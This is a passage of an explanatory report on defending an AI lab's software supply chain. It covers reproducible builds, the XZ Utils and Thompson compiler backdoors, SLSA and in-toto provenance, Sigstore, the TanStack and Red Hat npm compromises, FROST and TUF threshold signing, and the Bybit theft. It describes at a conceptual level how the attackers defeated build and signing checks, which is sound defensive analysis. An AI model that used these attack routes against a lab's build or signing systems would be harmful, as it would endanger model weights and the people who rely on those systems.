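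Now suppose both builders are clean, but one of the pinned dependencies already contained code to steal weights when the lab pinned it. Both builders download it, confirm that its hash matches the manifest, and produce `c48d`. The hash check guarantees that they use the same bad file.

### How much software reproduces today

#### Debian

Debian's rebuild service recreates the recorded build environment of each package that Debian distributes, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the official file. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC and server processors matched in "forky", Debian's next release, and 512 source packages failed. For "trixie", the current stable release, the figure was 95.6%.

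A separate Debian test builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions to find hidden causes of variation. An undated results page from Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky packages as reproducible in this test on the same processors. The test shows how sensitive reproducibility is to build conditions, but the rebuild service is the better guide to whether someone can check an official package.

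That May, Debian's release team declared that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages", as Reproducible Builds reported. Debian now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks updates that stop an existing package from reproducing. Packages that never reproduced can stay for now, and maintainers can request exceptions (Debian, 2026). The average also doesn't show which packages fail, and some of them would be valuable targets for an attacker. Notes from Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* list the Linux kernel and GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux, among those that don't reproduce reliably in practice.

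#### Nixpkgs

Nix is a package manager that identifies each package by a hash of everything that went into building it, which makes old build environments much easier to recreate. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of Nixpkgs, the Nix package collection, taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still built. The share that was bit-for-bit identical ranged from 69% to 91% depending on the snapshot, and trended upward. The same researchers' 2026 follow-up, which Reproducible Builds summarised, found a rate of up to 93% in 2024. Some outputs still differed despite near-perfect control over the inputs, and dates were again a common cause.

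Software without such records becomes harder to rebuild over time. In a 2026 paper summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had already confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. A lab that expects to investigate an old build should therefore keep its own copies of the inputs, because hashes alone can't restore a file that has disappeared from the internet.

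#### OSS Rebuild

Rebuilding is harder for Google's OSS Rebuild because it has to determine how other developers built their packages. It generates a likely build recipe, runs it and compares the result with the published file. Before comparing, it removes harmless differences, such as differences in archive compression, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025).

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) ran OSS Rebuild on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages. It rebuilt 56.5% of them, and 19.1% of those rebuilds were byte-identical to the file on PyPI, or about 11% of all the releases it tried. Most of the differences were in metadata, such as the version of the packaging tool. When they ignored such differences, 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from matching source counted as equivalent. A rebuild can fail simply because OSS Rebuild doesn't support the tool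 that packages the release, as happened with LiteLLM 1.83.13.

Solarin and colleagues got a lower figure. OSS Rebuild verified 158 of their 600 packages, but they had deliberately drawn half the sample from packages that the project doesn't yet cover. It verified about a third of the packages in the covered half.

These numbers are weak evidence of what a lab could achieve with its own code. Solarin and colleagues also built each package twice in their own environment, and 93% to 100% of the pairs were byte-identical, depending on the registry. Much of the difficulty with public registries is finding out which source, tools and steps the original builder used, and a lab already knows this for its own software. The lab should also require builds to be byte-identical, because an attacker might hide something in any difference that a verifier ignores.

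Compiled code is a bigger worry. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases with compiled components because neither of the rebuilding tools they tested builds them. Solarin and colleagues found that Python packages with compiled extensions pass verification far less often than pure Python ones. AI software depends heavily on such packages, including PyTorch, and a lab can't rebuild the chip makers' closed GPU libraries at all. Trained weights can't be verified by rebuilding either, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can currently repeat a training run bit for bit.

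### XZ Utils and malicious source

Rebuilding checks whether an artifact matches its source, so it can't help when the source is malicious. The best-known case is XZ Utils, a compression library in most Linux systems.

According to Suozzo, an attacker spent about three years winning the trust needed to take over the project. In early 2024, the attacker released versions containing a backdoor. On Debian and similar systems, it would have let the attacker run commands on a server through SSH, the standard remote login program, without logging in.

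The attacker split the XZ Utils backdoor into two parts. Most of it sat in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it appeared only in the release archive, the compressed bundle of source files that the maintainer publishes for each version. Distributions normally build from that archive, while reviewers tend to read the repository. Building the archive twice produced the same backdoored library, so the package passed as reproducible. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long.

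One response is to check the archive against the repository. Debaudit, a service that Reproducible Builds (2026) covered in March, tests whether Debian's source packages match the original project's code. If distributions had built XZ Utils from its repository, the disguised test data would have done nothing. The attacker could have committed the activating script too, but then reviewers would have had a chance to see it. But the check produces false alarms. Reproducible Builds (2024) relayed a finding that Linux distributions agree on the source for version 5.9 of zsh, a common command-line program, but that this source doesn't match the zsh repository.

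OSS Rebuild also records what a build does while it runs. When Suozzo's team traced the XZ Utils build, they found that it read test files even though testing was switched off, which earlier versions had never done. They also found that `head`, a simple tool for printing the start of a file, wrote out compiled code, which compilers normally produce. Suozzo admits that these oddities are easier to spot in hindsight, but a trace changes little between versions of a package, so a reviewer can look at just the changes. The method works less well on builds that run inside Python or Java, because the monitor can't easily see what the interpreter is doing.

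### Infected compilers

The $n$ rebuilders nearly always use the same compiler as well. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explains how an attacker could hide a backdoor in a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

Compilers are usually written in the language they compile, so people use the old version of a C compiler to build the new one. Suppose an attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source that inserts a secret password into the Unix login program whenever the compiler builds it. Anyone who read the source would see this rule, so the attacker adds a second one that inserts both rules whenever the compiler builds a compiler. The attacker builds and installs this version, then deletes both rules from the source. The source is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains both rules and inserts them into every new compiler built with it.

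A compiler that can recognise a login program and insert a backdoor could do the same to an inference server just as easily. If the lab's manifest pins an infected compiler, every rebuilder will produce the same compromised image, and a rule requiring all five rebuilders to agree will accept it. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't help if the infected compiler is used to do it, because it inserts the malicious code into the new one.

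#### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler published a test for this attack in 2005. His 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proves that the test works under stated assumptions. Let $C(s, X)$ be the program that results from compiling source $s$ with compiler $X$. The lab has a suspect compiler $A$, the source code $s_A$ from which it was supposedly compiled, and an unrelated compiler $T$.

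1. Compile $s_A$ with $A$ and check that the result is identical to $A$. An infected compiler can pass this check too, but if $A$ fails it, the later comparison won't mean much.
2. Compile $s_A$ with $T$ to get $A_1 = C(s_A, T)$. $A_1$ won't match $A$ byte for byte, because $T$ generates different machine code. But if $T$ is honest, $A_1$ behaves as $s_A$ specifies.
3. Compile $s_A$ again, this time with $A_1$, to get $A_2 = C(s_A, A_1)$.
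4. Compare $A_2$ with $A$.

If $A$ is clean, then $A$ and $A_1$ are two translations of the same source. They run different instructions but do the same thing, so they must produce identical results when they compile $s_A$, which means $A_2 = A$. If $A$ is infected, it contains the hidden rules and $A_2$ doesn't, so their digests differ.

The compiler $T$ can be slow, or even infected with something else, as long as it compiles $s_A$ correctly and doesn't carry a trap for this particular source. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to infect both compilers in advance, in compatible ways. Wheeler demonstrated the test on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler whose deliberate corruption the test detected.

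A match shows only that $A$ corresponds to $s_A$. If $s_A$ contains a backdoor in plain view, the test won't detect it, and the lab still faces the XZ Utils problem. The lab also needs a compiler's source code to run the test, so it can't test the closed compilers in some GPU toolkits.

#### Building up from a small seed

Another approach is to start from a program so small that a person can check it byte by byte. In 2023 GNU Guix, a Linux distribution and package manager, began building its packages from a 357-byte program called `hex0`, which turns typed hexadecimal digits into machine code. `hex0` builds a slightly more capable version of itself, and later stages build an assembler, then a very simple C compiler, then, a few stages later, an old version of GCC and eventually a modern one. Each stage has source code that people can read, so a Thompson-style backdoor can't pass silently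 from one compiler binary to the next.

This still relies on the operating system and processor that run the early stages, and somebody has to read all that source. But a lab could bootstrap or double-compile each compiler version just once, when adopting it, and pin the resulting digest in its manifests instead of repeating the process for every build.

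## Provenance attestations

Each rebuilder signs a statement linking a manifest's digest to an artifact's digest, which is a very short provenance attestation. A fuller one records which builder made the artifact, from which source and with which parameters. A cluster can use an attestation to distinguish an image made by the lab's release builder from one that an intruder wrote and got signed, as long as the system that signed the attestation has not been compromised.

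### Inside an attestation

Many provenance attestations use a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people and machines produce software. The statement starts with a subject, which is the artifact's name and digest, and then makes claims about it. SLSA defines a set of claims for builds, and recommends this format without requiring it. An attestation for the inference server image might contain:

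| Field | Made-up value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `inference-server`, digest `9f3a` | The artifact |
| Builder | `lab-release-builder` | The platform that ran the build |
| Source | Repository `serving`, branch `release`, commit `a41d` | The code that the build started from |
| Parameters | `target=production`, `debug=off` | Settings chosen by whoever started the build |
| Dependencies | Base image `77b0`, PyTorch `d2e9`, compiler `1c58` | Other files that the build fetched |
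| Run | Build 8812, with start and end times | Where to find the logs |

The builder then signs the whole statement. A verifier hashes the image it received and compares the result with the digest in the statement, so nobody can reuse an attestation for a different image. It also checks the signature with the builder's public key, so nobody can edit the commit or branch recorded in the statement after signing.

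SLSA doesn't require an attestation's list of dependencies to be complete, even at the highest build level, so a file can enter the build without being listed.

### A chain of signed steps

A release usually takes several steps, and someone could swap a file between them. To prevent this, in-toto's original design has the project's owner sign a layout, which lists the steps, the keys allowed to sign for each one, and the files that each step must receive from an earlier one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record, called a link, listing the hashes of the step's input and output files. The verifier then checks that an allowed key signed each link and that each file passed between steps has the same hash in both links.

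Suppose the lab's layout has a build step followed by a test step. The build link lists `9f3a` as its output. If an intruder replaces the image on the storage server between the two steps, the test link lists `e7b2` as its input, and verification fails.

The chain can't detect a change made inside a step. At SolarWinds, SUNSPOT put the original source file back after compilation, so a link that hashed the source before and after the step would have contained the genuine file's hash both times. A layout can require several workers to perform the same step and get the same result, which amounts to the k-of-n rule for rebuilders.

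### SLSA's levels

in-toto specifies how to record a step, but a record is only as reliable as the machine that made it. SLSA's *Build*, the part of the specification that grades build platforms, has four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
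| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the provenance signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

Levels 2 and 3 differ mostly in whom the verifier has to trust. According to SLSA, a verifier at Level 2 has to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, because code running inside a build may be able to interfere with the provenance. At Level 3, the verifier has to trust the platform's operators instead.

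The verifier has to keep a list of builders and decide in advance what level it trusts each one to meet, because an attestation doesn't prove its own level. A lab that runs its own builders has to make this assessment itself, ideally with a different team from the one that operates them.

SLSA dropped its requirements for source code in version 1.0 to concentrate on builds. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, brought them back as a separate Source Track:

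- Level 1 requires version control.
- Level 2 requires a reliable history of who changed what and when.
- Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of the repository's rules.
- Level 4 requires review by two people.

The word "continuous" matters because an attacker may turn off a branch's protection, as happened to LiteLLM in October 2026. Under the Source Track, the repository system attests to the rules in force when each change arrived, so a verifier could reject a commit that arrived while protection was off. But an intruder who controls the repository system can falsify that record too.

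### Signing with an identity

A builder that signs attestations with a stored key gives intruders another key to steal. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that a job uses once:

1. The build platform gives the job an identity token, a short signed message that names the repository, workflow and branch. (A workflow is a file that lists the steps of an automated job.)
2. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
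3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the attestation, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.
5. The job discards the private key. Anyone who verifies the signature later uses the recorded time to confirm that the certificate was still valid at signing.

The verifier trusts Fulcio and checks that the certificate names the expected workflow in the expected repository, so it doesn't need a separate key for each builder.

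But anyone who steals the identity token while it is valid can get a certificate in the job's name. npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, also accepts such tokens for trusted publishing, the method LiteLLM adopted on PyPI. Malware in the TanStack attack extracted one of these tokens from memory, although npm's documentation describes them as tokens that "cannot be extracted or reused".

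A lab would probably need to run its own copy of Sigstore, because the public log would reveal the names of its private repositories and branches. npm doesn't generate provenance for private repositories.

### Verification as a policy

Attackers repeatedly published malicious npm packages with valid provenance in 2026. The best-documented cases involved TanStack's packages in May and Red Hat's in June. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten malicious versions of a code generator in August, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September.

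It isn't enough to check that an artifact has a valid attestation. Anyone can open a free account, put malware in their own repository and build it on a hosted platform. The attestation will be valid, and it will accurately name the attacker's repository. Inside a lab where every engineer can start a build, any of them could also get a valid attestation for malware.

The purpose of build provenance, according to SLSA, is to let people compare how an artifact was built with how they expected it to be built. Somebody has to write those expectations down. For the inference server, the policy might be:

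| Check | Expected value | What the cluster might accept without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | `lab-release-builder`, under its own signing identity | An image from a poorly guarded research builder |
| Repository | `serving`, by permanent ID | An image from a lookalike repository |
| Branch | `release` | Code from a temporary branch that nobody reviewed |
| Workflow and parameters | The approved workflow, with `debug=off` | Good source built with bad instructions |
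| Reviews | A source attestation showing two reviewers | Code pushed from one stolen account |

#### Repository names

That policy uses the repository's permanent ID because someone else can take over a repository's name if its owner gives it up. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reported that researchers at Bloom Security found that npm's trusted publishing tied trust to the name. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, and GitHub, which owns npm, fixed it on October 2, almost four months after it was reported. npm now ties a new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful publication.

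#### The branch that nobody checked

On June 1, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's JavaScript packages. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised GitHub account, which the attacker used to push unauthorised commits. The attacker did not touch the protected main branch. According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), they created temporary branches, some lasting about a second, and put a counterfeit release workflow on each. GitHub ran each workflow as soon as its branch appeared.

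npm accepted the packages because it checks the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch. The counterfeit workflow had the right filename. A project can add a branch restriction through a GitHub feature called an environment, but this is optional. Boost Security concluded that Red Hat's project hadn't done so, because publishing from arbitrary branches worked. It hadn't seen the settings, and it published its analysis while the attack was still unfolding.

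The provenance was accurate. For one malicious package, it listed the branch as `oidc-61fff775`, which was clearly not a release branch. A consumer who accepted only builds from the main branch would have rejected the package. Boost Security quotes the researcher Adnan Khan as saying that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user. His comment seems a bit harsh, because a branch rule would have made the stolen account much less useful.

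#### Summary attestations

Checking every attestation for an image and its dependencies takes time, and thousands of machines in a cluster would repeat the same work. SLSA's verification summary attestation avoids this repetition. A trusted verifier checks the build provenance, source attestations, vulnerability scans and anything else the policy requires, then signs one statement that the image passed, so each machine only has to check that statement.

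This makes a strict policy practical, and a lab could keep the policy in one place instead of copying it to every cluster. But it also makes the verifier a better target, because an attacker who controls it can approve any image. The verifier therefore needs at least as much protection as the release builder.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within about six minutes. The malicious versions had valid attestations that named the right repository, workflow and branch. A later wave of the same attack reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. OpenAI's exposure in May also came through TanStack.

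#### From a pull request to npm

TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes an attack that chained three weaknesses. The attacker first opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code. An automated job then built the attacker's code to measure how the change would affect the size of TanStack's packages. The job used a GitHub trigger that runs with the main repository's privileges, and nobody had to approve the run.

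The workflow's author had recognized some of the danger and intended the job to have read-only permissions. But GitHub used a separate credential for saving to the build cache, a store of downloaded files that later jobs reuse, so the restriction didn't apply there. The attacker's code saved a poisoned copy of the project's dependencies under the label the release job would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, but the cache entry stayed.

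About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the poisoned cache and ran the malware inside it. The malware read the job's identity token from memory and used it to upload packages straight to npm. A second merge started another release job, which published a second malicious version of each package.

The project's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. Malware was running inside the publishing workflow, though TanStack concludes that the workflow "was not compromised". OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, more carefully states that nobody had modified the workflow.

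TanStack had no alert on its own releases. An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack admits it was lucky, because the malware broke the tests and a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

#### What a strict policy would have done

The attestations would have passed nearly every check in the inference server policy. The builder was GitHub's usual hosted machine. The repository, workflow and branch were correct, and the commit was a legitimate fix that a maintainer had merged. A source attestation wouldn't have helped, because the source was sound. The poisoned files came from the cache, which the policy didn't cover.

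SLSA suggests an alert for packages published by failed jobs. This alert would have caught the attack within minutes, because both release jobs failed but packages appeared on npm while they were running. It is worth having because it takes little effort, but an attacker can avoid it by not interfering with the tests.

npm's staged publishing might have stopped the attack. An automated job can use its identity token to submit a release but not to approve it. A maintainer has to approve the release with a second login factor. A maintainer would probably have questioned 84 unexpected releases, but I doubt a login prompt would have made much difference if the attacker had poisoned a release the maintainer was expecting. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that staged and trusted publishing, the strongest protections, remain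 optional.

### Whether the attack defeated Level 3

According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, although several reports described TanStack's malicious packages as carrying valid attestations for Level 3, SLSA's highest build level. Level 3 requires the build platform to stop one build from poisoning a cache that another uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or influencing a later build's environment. The TanStack attack did all three, so the platform didn't meet Level 3, and one that did would have blocked this route.

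SLSA is right that Level 3 describes the build platform. The reports treated it as a property of the attestation, which was an easy mistake to make because the attestation doesn't show how well the platform isolates its builds. Someone who had trusted the builder at Level 3 would have accepted the packages.

Getting that isolation on GitHub in May also took some care. According to SLSA, a project reaches Level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, which moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. The project would also have needed to keep its release job away from the common cache. In June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs outsiders can trigger may no longer write to the main branch's cache. TanStack removed the risky trigger and turned off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.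 npm's example release workflow now includes the comment "never use caching in release builds", which is good advice for a lab too.

SLSA concedes that provenance doesn't show "whether what ran was the code the producer intended to run". If an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, the artifact can be malicious even when the platform accurately records the builder, the source and the parameters. According to SLSA, no policy on the attestation can fix this.

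Level 3 would have stopped this attack, but it wouldn't stop every attack that ends with a valid attestation. It wouldn't have protected Red Hat, for example, because that attacker could start their own build from a branch they had written and didn't need to interfere with anyone else's. It also wouldn't keep out a poisoned dependency that the lab has pinned.

### What attestation adds against each attacker

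Attestation helps most against an attacker who can get images signed. If the cluster requires both a signature and a provenance attestation from a separately run system, it will reject a malicious image that the attacker got signed, because there is no attestation for the image's digest. The attacker would have to send the code through the release build, where a reviewer might see it.

Someone who steals the image-signing key faces the same obstacle, but someone who steals the attester's key can forge any provenance. Sigstore's short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they help less against automated attacks, since the TanStack attacker needed only six minutes. Fulcio's signing key also lasts much longer than the certificates it signs, and a lab that runs a private copy of Sigstore has to guard that key itself.

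An attacker who controls the policy can change the expected repository to their own or remove the requirement for provenance, so attestation can't keep them out. The attestations can still help investigators afterwards if the attacker can't delete them. After npm removed a malicious Red Hat package, Boost Security could still identify the branch it came from because the provenance remained in Sigstore's public log.

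Builder control is the hardest case. If the attacker controls one build on a Level 3 platform, isolation should keep them out of other builds and away from the signing key. If they control the platform, they also control the attester. Suppose an implant like SUNSPOT is running on `lab-release-builder`, underneath the builds. The attestation for the malicious image `e7b2` will correctly name commit `a41d`, the release branch and the usual parameters, and the cluster will accept it. The lab could detect the tampering by building `a41d` on a machine outside that platform and getting `9f3a` instead of `e7b2`.

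## Threshold signing

All the defences so far end with a signature, so somebody has to keep the private key that makes it. Threshold signing divides that key among $n$ holders so that any $t$ of them can sign together but fewer than $t$ cannot. An intruder who takes over one holder's machine cannot sign with that holder's piece alone.

### Splitting a secret

Most threshold schemes build on a secret-sharing method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

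Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The lab picks a random slope, here 3, to get the line

$$f(x) = 5 + 3x \pmod{17}$$

The secret is $f(0)$. Holder 1 receives $f(1) = 8$, holder 2 receives $f(2) = 11$ and holder 3 receives $f(3) = 14$. To recover the secret, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by weights that depend only on which holders take part, then add the results:

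$$\lambda_1 = \frac{3}{3-1} = 10, \qquad \lambda_3 = \frac{1}{1-3} = 8, \qquad 10 \cdot 8 + 8 \cdot 14 = 192 = 5 \pmod{17}$$

(Division works differently here. $3/2$ is 10 because $2 \cdot 10 = 20$, which leaves 3.)

Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from the number 8 alone, because each possible secret from 0 to 16 has exactly one slope that would give holder 1 an 8. For a threshold of three, the lab would use a parabola instead of a line, and for a threshold of $t$, a polynomial of degree $t - 1$. For real keys, the lab would use a prime of about 76 digits instead of 17.

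Secret sharing alone is a good way to back up a key, but it doesn't protect the key during signing. To sign, somebody has to rebuild the key from $t$ shares on one machine, and an intruder on that machine can copy it.

### Signing without assembling the key

FROST is a protocol that lets the holders sign without moving their shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in full. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are easiest to understand by starting with a single signer.

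Schnorr signatures use points on an elliptic curve, which have their own rule for addition. Multiplying a fixed public point $G$ by a number $s$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from $sG$ to $s$. So $s$ can be the private key and $Y = sG$ the public key. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$, called a nonce, uses it once, and computes

$$R = rG, \qquad c = H(R, Y, m), \qquad z = r + cs$$

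The signature is the pair $(R, z)$. Anyone can recompute $c$ and check that

$$zG = R + cY$$

This works because $zG = rG + c \cdot sG$. Since $z$ is a sum, several signers can each compute part of it.

#### Creating the shares

Connolly and colleagues do not require a particular method of key generation, but they describe one option, in which a trusted dealer creates the key, hands out the shares and then deletes the key and all copies of the shares from the dealer's machine. An intruder on that machine before the deletion gets the whole key.

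Distributed key generation avoids this. Each holder picks a random line, sends every other holder one point on it, and adds up the points they have. In the small example, the three holders might pick $2 + x$, $7 + 4x$ and $13 + 15x$. These add up to $5 + 3x$ modulo 17, but no machine ever computes the 5. Holder 1 has the values 3, 11 and 11, which add up to the share 8 modulo 17.

Each holder also publishes its line's coefficients multiplied by $G$, so that anyone can catch a holder who sends out inconsistent points. Holder 3, for example, can check that $14G = 5G + 3 \cdot 3G$ without learning either coefficient (5 or 3).

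#### The two rounds

A coordinator passes messages between the signers:

1. Each signer $i$ picks two secret nonces, $d_i$ and $e_i$, and sends the coordinator the commitments $D_i = d_iG$ and $E_i = e_iG$.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer hashes the public key, the message, the list and each signer's number to get the binding factors $\rho_i$. They then compute $R$ as the sum of all the $D_i + \rho_iE_i$, and $c = H(R, Y, m)$.
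4. Each signer returns a partial signature, $z_i = d_i + \rho_i e_i + \lambda_i s_i c$, where $s_i$ is their share.
5. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get $z$, and checks that $zG = R + cY$.

Here are holders 1 and 3 signing with made-up nonces and binding factors, and with $c = 4$:

| Signer | Share $s_i$ | Weight $\lambda_i$ | Nonces $d_i$, $e_i$ | $\rho_i$ | Partial signature $z_i$ |
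|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 4, 1 | 2 | $4 + 2 + 320 = 326 = 3$ |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 3, 2 | 3 | $3 + 6 + 448 = 457 = 15$ |

Multiples of $G$ repeat every 17 steps in this example, so the partial signatures, which add up to 18, give $z = 1$. The nonces add up to 15, so $R = 15G$, and the public key is $Y = 5G$. The check gives $15G + 4 \cdot 5G = 35G$, which equals $1G$, or $zG$, so the signature is valid. Neither signer has revealed its share.

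The binding factors tie each partial signature to one message and one set of commitments. This blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier Schnorr threshold schemes.

FROST stays secure against forgery even if an attacker controls the coordinator and $t - 1$ signers. However, a single signer can make a signing attempt fail by sending a bad partial signature or none at all. The coordinator can identify a signer who sent a bad partial signature by checking it against their public share, and then restart with a different signer.

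Signers must never use a nonce twice. Each repeat gives an observer another equation with the same unknowns, and after a few repeats the observer can solve for the signer's key share. Restoring a signing machine from a snapshot is therefore risky, because the snapshot may contain nonces the machine has already used.

### Separate signatures

A lab can also enforce a $t$-of-$n$ rule by giving each signer an ordinary signing key and having the cluster count valid signatures. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software update systems, uses this approach. A signed root file lists the keys for each role and how many of them must sign. The "targets" role, for instance, signs the list of files that machines may install. A verifier counts at most one signature per key, so nobody can reach the threshold by signing repeatedly with the same key.

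| | FROST | Separate signatures, as in TUF |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who signed | The signature doesn't show who took part | Each signature identifies its key |
| Changes to the verifier | None, if it already checks Ed25519, a common type of signature | It needs the list of keys and must count signatures |
| Replacing a signer | The holders create new shares, and the public key can stay the same | The root role signs a new list of keys |
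| Choice of algorithm | The same for every signer | Can differ from key to key |

Separate signatures are easier to audit after a compromise than a single FROST signature. If a malicious image reaches a cluster with three separate signatures, investigators know which three signers to examine. A FROST signature doesn't identify which signers took part, so investigators depend on the coordinator's logs, which an intruder may have edited.

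Replacing a signer requires care under either scheme. In TUF, a new root file needs signatures from a threshold of the old root keys and a threshold of the new ones. If the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs signatures from at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones. A machine that has been switched off for a year can download each root file it missed, in order, and check each one against the file before it.

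With FROST, an engineer who leaves the company may still have a working share. The remaining holders can make it useless by adding a random line that passes through zero. In the example, adding $4x$ gives $5 + 7x$, and the shares change to 12, 2 and 9. The secret is still 5, but combining the old share 8 with the new share 9 now gives 16. But two old shares still give 5, so the holders have to delete their old ones. If $t$ people might have kept old shares, the lab needs a new key.

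Separate signatures are probably the better default for a lab's own clusters, because the lab can change what its verifiers check. TUF can also limit a key to certain files, so a key for research images can't approve production ones. The lack of a similar separation helped Storm-0558 use a consumer key to access business mailboxes. FROST is more useful where a device accepts exactly one signature, such as when it checks firmware against a chip vendor's key.

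### How much a threshold reduces the risk

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, and a forger needs three of them. The chance of a forgery is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} (0.05)^k (0.95)^{5-k} \approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12%. A single key would have a 5% chance, so the threshold cuts the risk by a factor of more than 40.

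If there is also a 2% chance of one fault that exposes every holder at once, the total probability becomes $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0012 \approx 0.021$, or about 2.1%.

| Rule | Chance of forgery, independent holders | With a 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a lab should focus on reducing the chance of a shared fault rather than on raising the threshold. When a shared fault is possible, going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 adds almost no security, and it means that one lost key stops all signing. Reducing the chance of the shared fault from 2% to 0.5% would lower the 3-of-5 figure to about 0.6%.

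Shared faults are common. One administrator may be able to log in to all five signing machines, or all five may run the same signing program or use the same model of hardware module. The signers may also rely on the same interface to see what they are signing, which is how Bybit lost almost $1.5 billion.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. In early 2025 it kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet that required three separate signatures for every transaction. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that the wallet had six authorised signers. Staff proposed and approved transactions in a web application called Safe{Wallet} and signed them with keys held on hardware devices.

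On February 21, 2025, three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that malicious code in the web page replaced the transaction just before it reached the signer's device. After the signer approved it, the code restored the original details, so the next signer would also have seen a routine transfer. The transaction they actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. According to Curvegrid, the attackers emptied it within 13 Ethereum blocks, or less than three minutes.

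Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. DL News reported that later investigations by the security firms Sygnia and Verichains both traced the attack to a Safe{Wallet} developer's machine instead. According to Safe, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers hijacked the developer's cloud sessions to get past multi-factor authentication. They wrote their malicious code to act only on Bybit's transactions, much as SUNSPOT ignored every project except Orion.

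None of these accounts suggests that the attackers copied a key. Three authorised people signed with genuine keys, and the Ethereum network correctly accepted their signatures. Raising the threshold to six probably wouldn't have helped, since all six signers would have looked at the same false page.

Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis said in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on their hardware devices. That is true but slightly unfair to them. In Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction of what such a device could have displayed, the real and false transactions differed only in long strings of characters and a few numbers. The most important change was an operation type of 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had legitimately approved a type 1 transaction that January.

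Trail of Bits lists two earlier thefts, from the exchange WazirX in July 2024 ($230 million) and from Radiant Capital that October ($50 million), in which malware also showed signers something different from what they were signing.

#### What the theft means for software signing

An engineer who approves a software release is in a worse position than Bybit's signers. They see a digest such as `e7b2` and can't tell from it whether the file is a clean inference server. If an implant on the build machine altered the image, `e7b2` is the correct digest of the altered file, so five honest engineers could all approve it even if their screens display it accurately.

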